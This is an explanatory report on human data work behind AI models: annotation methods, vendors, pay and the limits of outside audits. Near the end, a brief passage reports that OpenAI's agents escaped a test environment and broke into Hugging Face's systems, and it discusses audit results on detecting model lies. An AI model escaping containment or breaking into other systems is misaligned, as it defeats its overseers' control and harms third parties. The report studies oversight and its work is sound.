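# Secrecy in AI Data Work and What Outsiders Can Audit

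## How human work enters an AI model and who supplies it

Data work is human work that produces, labels, ranks, grades or checks the material companies use to train and test AI models. Data workers may be employees, agency staff or independent contractors. Some write answers for a chatbot to imitate. Others judge which of two answers is better, write marking schemes, try to provoke a model into dangerous output, or sort violent and abusive text so that software can learn to recognise it. Companies rely on this work to determine much of how a model behaves, including what it refuses, when it adds a warning and how it handles questions on which people disagree.

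Many data workers sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to reveal specified information, and many work through one or more intermediaries rather than directly for the developer, the company that trains the model. Outsiders who want to know who shaped a model's values usually don't have the workers' names, their instructions or a complete list of suppliers. How much that matters depends on how the work enters the model, which is a fairly mechanical process.

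### From written answers to rubrics

*Humans in the AI loop*, an explainer by the charity Privacy International, divides the training of a language model into three stages: self-supervised learning, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous, mostly unlabelled body of writing, such as a crawl of the web. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. Most data work goes into the two later stages.

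In supervised fine-tuning, a data worker receives a prompt, such as a request to explain a clause in a tenancy agreement, and writes the reply that a good assistant would give. The developer then adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. For a prompt x and a reply consisting of the words y₁ to y_T, training minimises −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1}), which is larger when the model gives the worker's words lower probabilities. The model therefore learns the worker's phrasing, caveats and omissions more or less directly.

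Writing is slow, though, and people can often recognise a better answer sooner than they can compose one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) exploits this. Workers compare answers to the same prompt, and their choices form preference data: records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. The developer uses those records to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number r. In the usual set-up the numbers must satisfy

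P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

as closely as possible, so that a large gap in reward corresponds to near-certainty that a person would choose A. As *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the point of the reward model is scale. Human judgement is scarce, and the reward model can grade far more answers than any workforce could read. The developer then trains the main model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. No person reads most of the answers that the reward model grades.

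Workers often disagree with each other. The same paper puts agreement at 76% among the annotators whom OpenAI screened for its GPT-3 work and at 63% among Anthropic's. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a paper on what annotators' judgements are for, reports that Anthropic's 2022 team chose not to filter workers by agreement. The team picked people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped that data from a diverse crowd would work as well as a smaller, more heavily checked dataset. A preference dataset therefore reflects the developer's decision about whose judgement to collect.

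Google DeepMind's researchers, also in 2022, asked workers something narrower: had the model broken a particular rule, such as the rule against offering financial advice? Rubrics take this further. A rubric is a list of scoring criteria for a given prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y)

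where c_k is a criterion, s is the score that answer y gets on it and w_k is its weight. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria for a question about chest pain: the answer urges emergency care (weight 5), avoids a confident diagnosis (weight 3) and stays under 200 words (weight 1). An answer that does the first and last but announces a heart attack earns 6 points out of 9. Usually another AI model does the marking. Some developers instead hand the whole rubric to that model and ask for one overall score; *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) tested both methods and found that training on rubrics clearly beat training on a single overall rating given without one.

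A small run in *Autorubric* (2026) gives a sense of the leverage. It used 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 yes-or-no criteria each, all curated by experts, and kept a fifth of the prompts back for checking. A Google model did the marking. Multiplying out the batch settings, about 2,400 criteria yielded some 95,000 separate verdicts over 50 training steps, for about $12 in marking costs. In RLHF the human contribution is a large pile of judgements. Here it is a much smaller pile of rules, and each rule applies again and again. (Models can also draft the rubrics, as Shan and Shao describe, and can supply the preferences too.)

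Two other kinds of data work concern harm. Some workers probe a model for harmful output, which the industry calls red-teaming. They write prompts meant to extract material such as instructions for violence or self-harm. A successful prompt can become a test question, or a training item once somebody has written or chosen a safe reply to it. Other workers label harmful content. The developer uses their labels to train a classifier that screens training data, users' requests or the model's answers, so where labellers draw the line between "graphic" and "acceptable" can determine what reaches the model. In May 2024, 97 data workers and content moderators in Nairobi said in an open letter, quoted by Privacy International, that such work involved watching murder, beheadings and child abuse, often for more than eight hours a day.

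### One preference item, from prompt to training signal

Commercial preference data is rarely open to inspection, but the chipmaker Nvidia has published a large set and explained how it was made. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 items judged by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions.

The researchers took each prompt from one of two public collections of prompts that real users had typed to chatbots. Two models from a pool of 17 each answered it. After filters removed unsafe material, each prompt and its two answers went to a vendor, a company that sells data work to developers. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, science and coding items, and Translated supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each item independently, following labelling guidelines, the written instructions and scoring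 criteria that data workers use to decide which answers to prefer. Coding annotators, for example, had to consider whether a program had enough explanatory comments. Each annotator chose a point on a six-step scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or declared neither answer valid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators could search the web but could not consult an AI model.

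The researchers then drop any item for which even one annotator called both answers invalid. For the rest, they keep the three closest scores, discard the item if those three still differ by more than two points, and round the average to a whole number. Suppose five people gave −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1, and their average rounds to −2, so the item enters training as a clear win for the first answer even though two of the five people preferred the second.

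By this point the item could have left the following records behind:

- the prompt, the two answers and the names of the models that wrote them;
- the version of the guidelines in force that day;
- the vendor, and any firm to which the vendor passed the job;
- a worker identifier, generally a code, tied to whatever the vendor knows about the person's degree, languages or work history;
- the time of the judgement and how long it took;
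- each worker's score and written reason;
- any correction by the worker or a reviewer, and any decision to throw the judgement out;
- the final number.

Checks on data workers can be quite detailed. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on teaching AI agents to handle personal information, tracked annotation times to catch people who rushed and used an AI model to flag vague explanations. Workers had to commit to an answer before seeing an analysis of the case, and could then revise it. When a manual review confirmed that someone's work was poor, the project deleted all of that person's contributions.

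The reward model uses only the prompt, the two answers and the final number. A developer can train it without receiving the rest of the record of the work, which may stay with the vendor or disappear.

Yet the missing fields can matter. Nvidia's data names the vendor for each item, which makes it possible to compare them. Judgements from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" for one answer or the other, while those from Translated's cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to take firmer positions, and that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. The coding prompts came from the same older collection, but their scores resemble the rest of Scale AI's, which counts a little against the second explanation. However, coding questions may separate good answers from bad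 ones more sharply, so the cause of the difference remains uncertain.

### Who supplies the work

Developers do some data work themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had drafted engineers to label data in a unit of 6,500 people, which angered them considerably. Vendors supply much of the rest, and they differ in how they find and pay people.

Outsourcing firms such as Appen, TELUS Digital and Sama, often called BPOs ("business process outsourcing"), employ or contract workers to do tasks for client companies. Online platforms such as Clickworker and Scale AI's Remotasks offer tasks to a large pool of independent contractors, who are paid per task and sometimes only if the client accepts the result. A newer group works more like recruitment agencies. Mercor began in 2023 as an AI hiring tool and now finds lawyers, doctors and engineers for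 AI developers. Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) places Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 in the same business. The categories overlap, and workers on many of these projects never learn the client's name.

The best public account of which technology companies use which data-work suppliers comes from the Dutch research organisation SOMO. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counts at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These are minimum figures because Silva worked from press reports, union statements and company publications. Cloud companies also resell the labour. Amazon, for example, has run Mechanical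 Turk since 2005 and advertises access through it to more than 500,000 contractors.

### Size, workforce and pay

Most of the available figures come from companies with something to sell. Mercor's chief executive gives the company's figures in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), and *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026) adds a revenue figure that Foody had posted on X. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays, in Chinese, the contents of a Mercor financial document seen by the news outlet The Information. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026) gives the company's daily payroll. For the whole industry, *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says* (Combs) covers a 2025 study that Scale AI paid for and the consultancy Oxford Economics produced.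 *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) covers Scale AI's own size, largely by retelling a Business Insider report.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, valuation | $20bn (November 2026) | Vendor: Foody |
| Mercor, annualised revenue | over $2bn (June 2026) | Vendor: its chief executive, in Riley |
| Mercor, revenue for January to June 2026 | $614m, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models | Vendor's financial document, in 茄子 |
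| Mercor, network | over 5 million "experts" | Vendor: Foody |
| Mercor, daily payroll | over $4m to 30,000 contractors | Vendor, in The Star |
| Scale AI, full-time staff | about 1,300 (mid-2026) | Press report, in Faisal |
| People with earnings from annotation | nearly 200,000, plus 9,000 full-time jobs | Study paid for by a vendor, in Combs |
| US market in 2030 | $19bn | Study paid for by a vendor, in Combs |
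| Whole sector's revenue by 2034 | $10.2bn | Market-intelligence firm, in Silva |
| Hourly pay, US workers at Appen on Google's AI | $10, later $14.50 | Press reports, in Silva |
| Hourly pay, general annotation | $10–25 in the US, as low as $2 in Kenya | Press investigations and workers' accounts, 2023–24, in Privacy International |
| Hourly pay, professionals | up to $150 and beyond | Press report: Bianet |

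Some of these figures are consistent with each other. According to the financial document, about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. Two-thirds of $2bn a year is about $3.7m a day, close to the daily payroll the company claims.

Other figures need careful reading. Foody describes the five million as "getting paid", but the company's own figures show it pays 30,000 people on a given day, or about 0.6% of that number. They earn an average of about $133 each that day, which is less than one hour's pay at the top professional rate, so either typical rates are much lower or most people work short days. The two market forecasts cannot both be right if they define the market the same way, because one puts revenue in the United States alone at nearly twice what the other forecasts for the whole sector four years later.

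### Why professionals, and why mass labelling continues

A comparison helps train a reward model only if the person making it can tell which answer is better. Almost anyone could do that when chatbots wrote clumsy paragraphs, but far fewer people can choose between two competent-looking legal memos or find the bug in a long program. Wang and colleagues therefore required a relevant degree for science items and software work experience for coding items. They also point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025 despite having the strongest models. Foody argues that each of more than 800 US occupations includes work on which nobody has yet tested a model. This claim serves Mercor's commercial interests, but the company's revenue suggests that developers accept much of it. Experts charge more per hour, but rubrics probably help justify the price because criteria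 written in an hour can be used to grade thousands of answers.

Companies still use cheaper labour because much of the work requires volume or ordinary judgement. Nvidia set no specialist requirement for the general items that make up 46% of its dataset, and it required fluency but no degree for the multilingual items. Classifiers for violent or abusive material need large numbers of labelled examples in many languages. Silva recounts a January 2026 strike over pay and union recognition by workers in Dublin who did AI training and other tasks for Meta through the outsourcing firm Covalen. The evidence that workers in Kenya earned two dollars an hour is older, and rates there may have changed since.

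Simulated workplaces, in which software can check whether an AI agent completed a task, could replace part of both workforces. People still have to decide what counts as completing the task. Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds such environments, in July 2026.

### Meta's purchase of half of Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3bn in Scale AI, then the best-known vendor, for a 49% stake. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI effort. Google, which reportedly paid Scale AI about $150m a year, a fifth of its revenue, moved quickly to cut ties, and other clients paused or ended their contracts. A month later Scale AI cut 14% of its workforce; Silva puts the cuts at 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. The company told SOMO that it remains independent and that no evidence links the investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

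Google's worry is understandable, because a vendor sees the prompts, the guidelines and the weak spots that a developer is paying to fix. *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a blog post from the vendor Scale AI, makes the same point, arguing that training data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Fenkell is writing about Chinese developers, to whom Scale AI refuses to sell, but the reasoning applies equally to a domestic competitor.

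Scale AI has since turned towards selling finished applications to businesses and governments. It hired a new chief executive from Google Cloud in July 2026, and *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reported that applications were then on course to overtake the data business within 18 months. In early December, Scale AI laid off dozens of people from the team that serves the leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, though it says it is still investing in that work. Mercor's valuation doubled from $10bn in October 2025 to $20bn in November 2026. Scale AI's lost contracts may have gone to Mercor, but growth in the whole market would produce the same figures. Mercor also lost business from a large client, Meta, which suspended its work with the company after a data breach in the spring of 2026 and had not resumed it by late July.

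Vendors also disagree about selling to China. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans an Asian office for 2027 and is seeking Chinese developers as clients. China also has its own vendors, and investors have valued one with $30m of orders at $1bn, according to The Information's *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*.

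## What an outside audit of data work would need to see

External auditability is the degree to which someone independent of the developer can obtain and check the evidence needed to test a claim about a model. It depends on the claim and on who is checking it, so asking whether a model is auditable in general isn't very useful. For example, a developer might claim that doctors ranked its medical answers and that it paid them $100 an hour. Testing these two claims would require different documents, and a labour inspector may have a right to see the payroll when a university researcher does not.

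An audit's independence depends partly on who carries it out and who pays for it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes internal audits, which a company's own team carries out, from external ones by regulators, audit firms, researchers or civil society groups. Companies rarely share the results of internal audits, and outsiders tend not to trust them. By this definition, a vendor that checks its own annotators is doing an internal audit, however careful the checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of audits for the leading AI companies, in which someone other than the company under examination would pay for the stricter audits.

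### Published, recorded or tested

Auditability is different from transparency, provenance and verification, though people often use those three words to mean it. Transparency means a company publishes information. Some writers also count private reports to a regulator, but Brundage and colleagues use the word only for full public disclosure, which is clearer. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who made it, under what instructions and through which companies. Verification means someone can test whether a claim or a record is true.

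A few cases show how these come apart:

- A developer announces on its website that all its data workers earn a living wage, and nobody outside can see a payslip. This is transparency without verification.
- A vendor's database holds the worker's code, the guideline version and the time spent for every judgement, but only the vendor's staff can open it. The provenance is excellent and the public knows nothing. The record may also be wrong, for example if a worker lent the account to a cousin.
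- Anyone can count the items in Nvidia's public preference dataset and compare the total with the 40,476 that the company reported. That is verification, and it requires no record of who did the annotating.
- An auditor reads a vendor's payroll in a secure room, under a confidentiality agreement, and publishes one sentence confirming the wage claim. Here there is verification with almost no transparency.

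Cryptography may eventually do some of that last auditor's work. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the idea to audits of software that contains AI. But such a proof covers only the records that go into it. If someone entered false wages in a file, a valid proof that every wage in it exceeds $15 doesn't show that workers were paid that much.

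External auditability can be high where transparency is low, and vice versa. It depends much more on provenance than on transparency, because auditors can only inspect records that exist.

### Four questions to ask about data work

"Who shaped this model?" is really several questions, and different evidence answers each.

| Question | Minimum evidence | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgements did the developer use? | A code for the worker on every judgement; the workforce's background by group; the rules for dropping or weighting judgements | Auditors and researchers; the public could use summary figures |
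| What instructions did the workers follow? | Every dated version of the labelling guidelines and rubrics; the tests and corrections that workers received | Anyone, if the developer publishes them; otherwise auditors and regulators |
| Are the data what the vendor says they are? | The developer's order; a random sample of raw judgements, drawn by the auditor; logs to compare it with | Accredited auditors; regulators with powers over the vendor |
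| Under what conditions did people work? | Contracts, pay and time records, including subcontractors'; private interviews with workers | Labour regulators and accredited auditors; the public could use a summary |

"Accredited auditor" is partly a job for the future, because Brundage and colleagues were still recommending an accreditation scheme in January 2026.

A headcount of annotators can badly mislead an auditor about whose judgements were used. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback in one 2022 dataset, and that five people supplied half of the feedback in another from 2021. It proposes attaching a pseudonymous code to each piece of feedback and disclosing as much about the annotators' backgrounds as privacy allows. The codes let an auditor measure how much of the feedback came from a few people without learning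 anybody's name.

Records of which annotator gave each label also let an auditor test how far the result depends on particular people, which is impossible with only the final labels. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

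How much the workers' identity matters depends on what the developer wants from them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgement, annotators whose answers serve as evidence, and annotators who have some authority to decide how the model should behave. An auditor should look most closely at the instructions if the workers merely extend the designers' judgement, but the workers' backgrounds become central if the developer claims that they speak for the public.

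To know what instructions workers received, an auditor would need to see more than the current guidelines. Workers also learn from entry tests and from reviewers who send work back, and the firm positions of Scale AI's annotators in Nvidia's data may have come from that kind of training. The audit would also need to cover more than the biggest datasets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on what they publish, has an indicator for the instructions behind a developer's five largest sources of human-generated data. Rubrics could easily fall outside the top five, since a short list of criteria can be used for so much of the grading.

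Auditors can check a vendor's claims mostly by sampling. Suppose a vendor promises that licensed nurses wrote every answer, but 1% of the answers came from a chatbot. A random sample of n answers has a 0.99ⁿ chance of containing no fakes, or about 5% for 300 answers. A fairly small sample would therefore probably include a fake, but the auditor would still have to recognise it, perhaps from an implausibly short writing time or a licence number that doesn't exist. This calculation doesn't hold if the vendor picks the sample. It also doesn't hold if the auditor's list of answers is incomplete, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

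Pay records have a similar gap, because they leave out unpaid time. The minimum evidence on working conditions therefore includes interviews with workers, preferably without a manager in the room. Working conditions can also affect the data, because workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry.

### Five levels of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures about training data by what the developer must hand over. Level 1 is descriptions, and level 2 is access to the data. The right-hand column applies the paper's scheme to data work.

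| Level | What the developer discloses | What an auditor of data work gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, types of source, use of synthetic data, personal or copyrighted content, cleaning and filtering | Perhaps the rules for discarding judgements; little about people |
| 1b: supply-chain information | How and from whom the data came, consent, licences, vendors, contracts, and who the data workers were and how they were paid | Specific claims about workers and companies, which still need checking |
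| 2a: membership access | A yes or no on whether a given item is in the data | A worker who kept a copy of an answer could learn whether it went into training |
| 2b: subset access | Samples or portions of the data, or the instructions for generating it | Items to mark again, and possibly the guidelines |
| 2c: full access | Everything used in one or more stages of training or testing | Counts across the whole dataset, if the worker codes are still attached |

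For data work, full access does not include every lower level of access. Shen and colleagues list dataset information, membership access and subset access among what it includes, but not supply-chain information. An auditor who received every prompt, pair of answers and score would have a reward model's complete training set and still not know which vendor supplied it.

Checking whether workers' judgements represent some wider group belongs to level 2, because it takes a large random sample or the whole dataset. Even then, the result may not hold for the model. As Shen and colleagues point out, a developer can give under-represented views extra weight in training, so neither a lopsided dataset nor a balanced one guarantees a model to match. An auditor would therefore need the weights used in training as well as the data.

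For claims about labour, their minimum is level 1b. They are pessimistic about checking these claims, because consumers currently can't and regulators may have to rely on complaints from people who know that a disclosure is false. Enforcement of the disclosure itself is also weak. For data access, one test is whether the developer used the samples it disclosed, which statistical comparisons can help to establish. The other is whether it disclosed everything it used, which is very hard to test without already knowing what to look for.

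### Model maps and the missing workers

*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) documents the origins of 15 model families as graphs, which the researchers built by hand from technical reports. The nodes are websites, datasets, benchmarks, models and AI services. Each arrow marks one of 13 kinds of dependency, such as training on a dataset or using one model to filter another's data, and has a passage of text attached as evidence. The researchers recorded 1,161 distinct items and 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model.

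Tracing data that far back turns up things that developers may not know. The team behind OLMo 3, an unusually open model, avoided depending directly on Meta's Llama models because of their licence. But one of OLMo 3's datasets included prompts from a second dataset, which had drawn them from a third, where Llama had rewritten them.

A map's size is a poor guide to a model's complexity. The map of OLMo 3 has 681 nodes and the map of Anthropic's Claude 4 has 56, largely because closed developers disclose less. In maps of closed models, a larger share of the arrows also start from an unnamed source.

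The scheme does not include people. It would show Nvidia's preference data as a single dataset node, with no separate place for Scale AI, Translated or the 6,400 annotators. Its "preference learning" arrow runs from one model to another and covers cases where a model supplies the ratings. Hong and colleagues chose this scope, but it could change because they designed the framework to take extra fields and relationships. Nodes for vendors and guideline versions would be easy to add but harder to fill in from public reports.

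### What the finished model can't reveal

An auditor can't verify claims about workers by studying the model instead of the paperwork. The finished model depends only on the training data and the other inputs to the calculation, such as the starting model, the number of steps and the random seed. Wages aren't among those inputs. If a workforce in Nairobi on $2 an hour and one in Boston on $50 gave the same scores to the same answers, the developer would get the same model from both, and an auditor couldn't find out by prompting it which workforce had been used. Low pay may change the data by making people careless, but carelessness has many other causes, so signs of it wouldn't establish that pay was low. Shen and colleagues also conclude that querying a model can't show whether a developer reported pay and consent accurately.

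People have tried to infer who the workers are from the output anyway. The best-known case is "delve", which ChatGPT used so often that readers came to treat it as a sign of machine-written text. In 2024 a *Guardian* writer traced the habit to African annotators, arguing that the word is common in Nigerian business English. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a large corpus and found "delve into" most frequent in several Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. The corpus consists of online news, so the finding doesn't quite rule out the claim about business English, but it removes most of the reason to believe it. Meanwhile, Nigerians had to defend their ordinary vocabulary against the suspicion that a machine wrote it.

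*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) makes this kind of inference more carefully. It compares a small Llama model before and after Meta's tuning, and finds that "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Juzek and Ward then asked 400 recruits, 90% of them from Africa, to choose between paired abstracts of about the same length, one with more of the words that tuning had boosted. After exclusions, the versions with more of these words won by 52.4% to 47.6%. This preference is small but real, and over enough comparisons it could plausibly push a model towards such words.

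The experiment is much weaker evidence about who Meta's annotators were. The recruits were stand-ins for those annotators, there was no comparison group from richer countries, and the researchers had removed "delve" and similar notorious words from the test. Juzek and Ward say undisclosed procedures and datasets make such research difficult.

### How much access is enough

Most research on auditors' access concerns dangerous capabilities, deception or bias, so its lessons for data work are indirect. The most useful lesson comes from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026). They trained small "probe" networks to do three audit tasks and varied each probe's access to the target model, number of queries and size.

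What helped an audit depended on the task. More queries and a bigger probe greatly improved estimates of whether a classifier treats two groups differently, while seeing inside the model barely helped. For detecting a developer that swaps in a false answer, seeing inside the model helped and more queries didn't. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the probe scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, however many queries it had.

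Results for detecting lies by language models fell in between. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90, and one with 100 transcripts and access to a single internal layer scored 0.92. Combining the larger set of transcripts with internal access gave 0.98. But on kinds of lies absent from their training data, even probes with the fullest access averaged only 0.67.

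Goyal and colleagues say their method could cover training data and internal documentation, but they didn't test it on either. Those are the resources that matter for most questions about data work. An auditor checking wages, for example, might settle the question with a hundred payslips, while complete access to a model's internals wouldn't help.

Existing proposals would make this evidence hard for auditors to get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three tiers of information for outside evaluators. "Human data contractors" appear only in the top tier, "comprehensive" disclosure, which is paired with full access to the model's internals. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues worry that competitors could copy a developer's methods of choosing data. That concern is reasonable for examples and selection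 criteria, but less convincing for vendors' names, many of which SOMO collected from press reports and company publications.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. A first-level audit lasts weeks, and the auditor largely trusts the company's statements about training. A second-level audit lasts months and includes subsets of the training data and interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. An auditor at that level could probably say something about instructions and about whose judgements the developer used, if the subsets kept their worker codes. Brundage and colleagues give auditors all the training data and the authority to examine any process only at the third level, which they expected to be feasible in early 2027 at best.

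Even that authority may cover only the developer, while a vendor holds the payroll and the raw logs. An auditor could reach the vendor through inquiries to outside parties, which the paper lists as possible evidence. Few auditors seem to do so. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems with several components, found that only a quarter discussed explicit vendor involvement. It contrasts this with medical devices, where a shared audit programme gives regulators full access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that no single party sees the whole of a complex AI system. Internal teams have the deepest technical access, and outsiders often notice behaviour that controlled tests miss.

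Practice lags behind these proposals. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public from the report. If a serious security breach gets so little scrutiny, a labelling contract seems unlikely to get more unless the law requires it.

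### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer publishes detailed rules for how its model should behave but keeps its labelling guidelines secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* rightly has separate indicators for the two. Anyone can test whether the model follows the published rules by asking it questions, but the public can't check whether workers applied those rules. The rules might require balance on contested political questions, while the guidelines list which questions count as contested. If the model then treats a political question as settled, an outsider can't tell whether this came from the list, from workers who ignored it or from a later stage of training.

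Nobody can test every question, and the guidelines would show an auditor where to look. They are also the only direct evidence of what the developer asked for, which matters if the dispute is about responsibility. Behaviour is what affects users, though, and for a narrow rule, such as never giving out a home address, testing it may be nearly enough.

If a developer named every vendor but released no data, labour conditions would become easier to audit, but little else would. A labour regulator would know which firms to inspect, and workers could recognise their employer on the list and complain. A researcher could do very little, because a list of names doesn't allow comparison between vendors or include the instructions given to workers. Nvidia's vendor labels were informative only because they came with scores. Checking that the list was complete would require payment records from the developer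 and from each vendor that passed work on.

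## Whether data workers or their instructions shape a model's values

Data workers' identities may only partly reveal whose values a model absorbed, though people who want developers to trace these workers often assume otherwise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers listed these contractors and also themselves, because they had written the instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also included OpenAI's customers, who had typed most of the prompts.

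People disagree about which influence is largest. Some researchers stress the workers' backgrounds and judgement. Others think guidelines and reviewers leave workers so little discretion that the people who write the guidelines matter more. A newer view is that developers' written rules for the model, which AI systems increasingly apply in place of human raters, now outweigh both.

### What workers' backgrounds change

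*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether raters' backgrounds affect their ratings. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the answers came from one pool of 1,761 items about gender, so differences in topic couldn't explain differences between groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories and probably describe odds, so the gaps in average scores may be much smaller. Of 20 possible effects of gender, age, politics and ethnicity on the five qualities, seven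 were statistically significant.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven small models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups they compared. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models scored nearly 5 points higher on emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', and when trained on white participants' ratings rather than Black participants'. These effects are real but modest. The scores also came from an AI model, whose standard for emotional awareness may be closer to some groups' than to others'.

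People within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. How a developer combines conflicting ratings can matter more than whose ratings they are. Training on every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, while training on the majority verdict cut it by 0.158. That difference of 0.084 is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. An outsider couldn't tell from a list of workers which method the developer used. Requiring full agreement cut toxicity the least, by 0.039, but it also discarded most of the data, because raters disagreed about some 85% of the items.

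Researchers disagree about whether an annotator's background predicts their labels. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026), Orlikowski and colleagues tried in 2023 to predict toxicity labels by grouping annotators by one attribute at a time, such as age. Their model did no better than one that ignored the attributes or one that grouped people at random. The 2026 paper reached a different conclusion from the same data. Orlikowski and colleagues published another attempt in 2025, in which they gave a Llama model a description of each annotator. According to *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), the demographic details again did not help.

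Even the negative results are compatible with what Ali and colleagues found, because two groups can differ on average while their members differ far more among themselves. Replacing one workforce with another changes the average, but an auditor who knows only a worker's age and politics still can't tell how that worker judged any particular item.

Individuals can matter a great deal when a few people do much of the work. Five people supplied half of the feedback in OpenAI's 2021 dataset for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (2021) reports a total of 56 contractors, so each of the top five supplied about 10% of the feedback on average, and each of the other 51 about 1%.

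Even a perfectly representative workforce can choose only between the answers it is shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to pick between answers that expressed contrasting values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The team also gave the same prompts, in English, to 21 language models. Almost all of the models' answers were secular and stressed self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences.

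Developers usually sample the candidate answers from such models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers at a time, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a model for four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. A devout annotator who sees four secular replies to a bereaved user can't show the developer a preference for a religious one. Whoever decides how to generate the candidates therefore has some influence on the model's values, even without being a data worker or writing any guidelines.

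### How much room the guidelines leave

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, which probably made them more interchangeable. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose judgements had trained them, and 69.6% by the group left out. The drop is small, but the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time by OpenAI's count, which left little room for a higher score. The test is also weak evidence about contested values, because most of the prompts were ordinary requests to write, explain or brainstorm.

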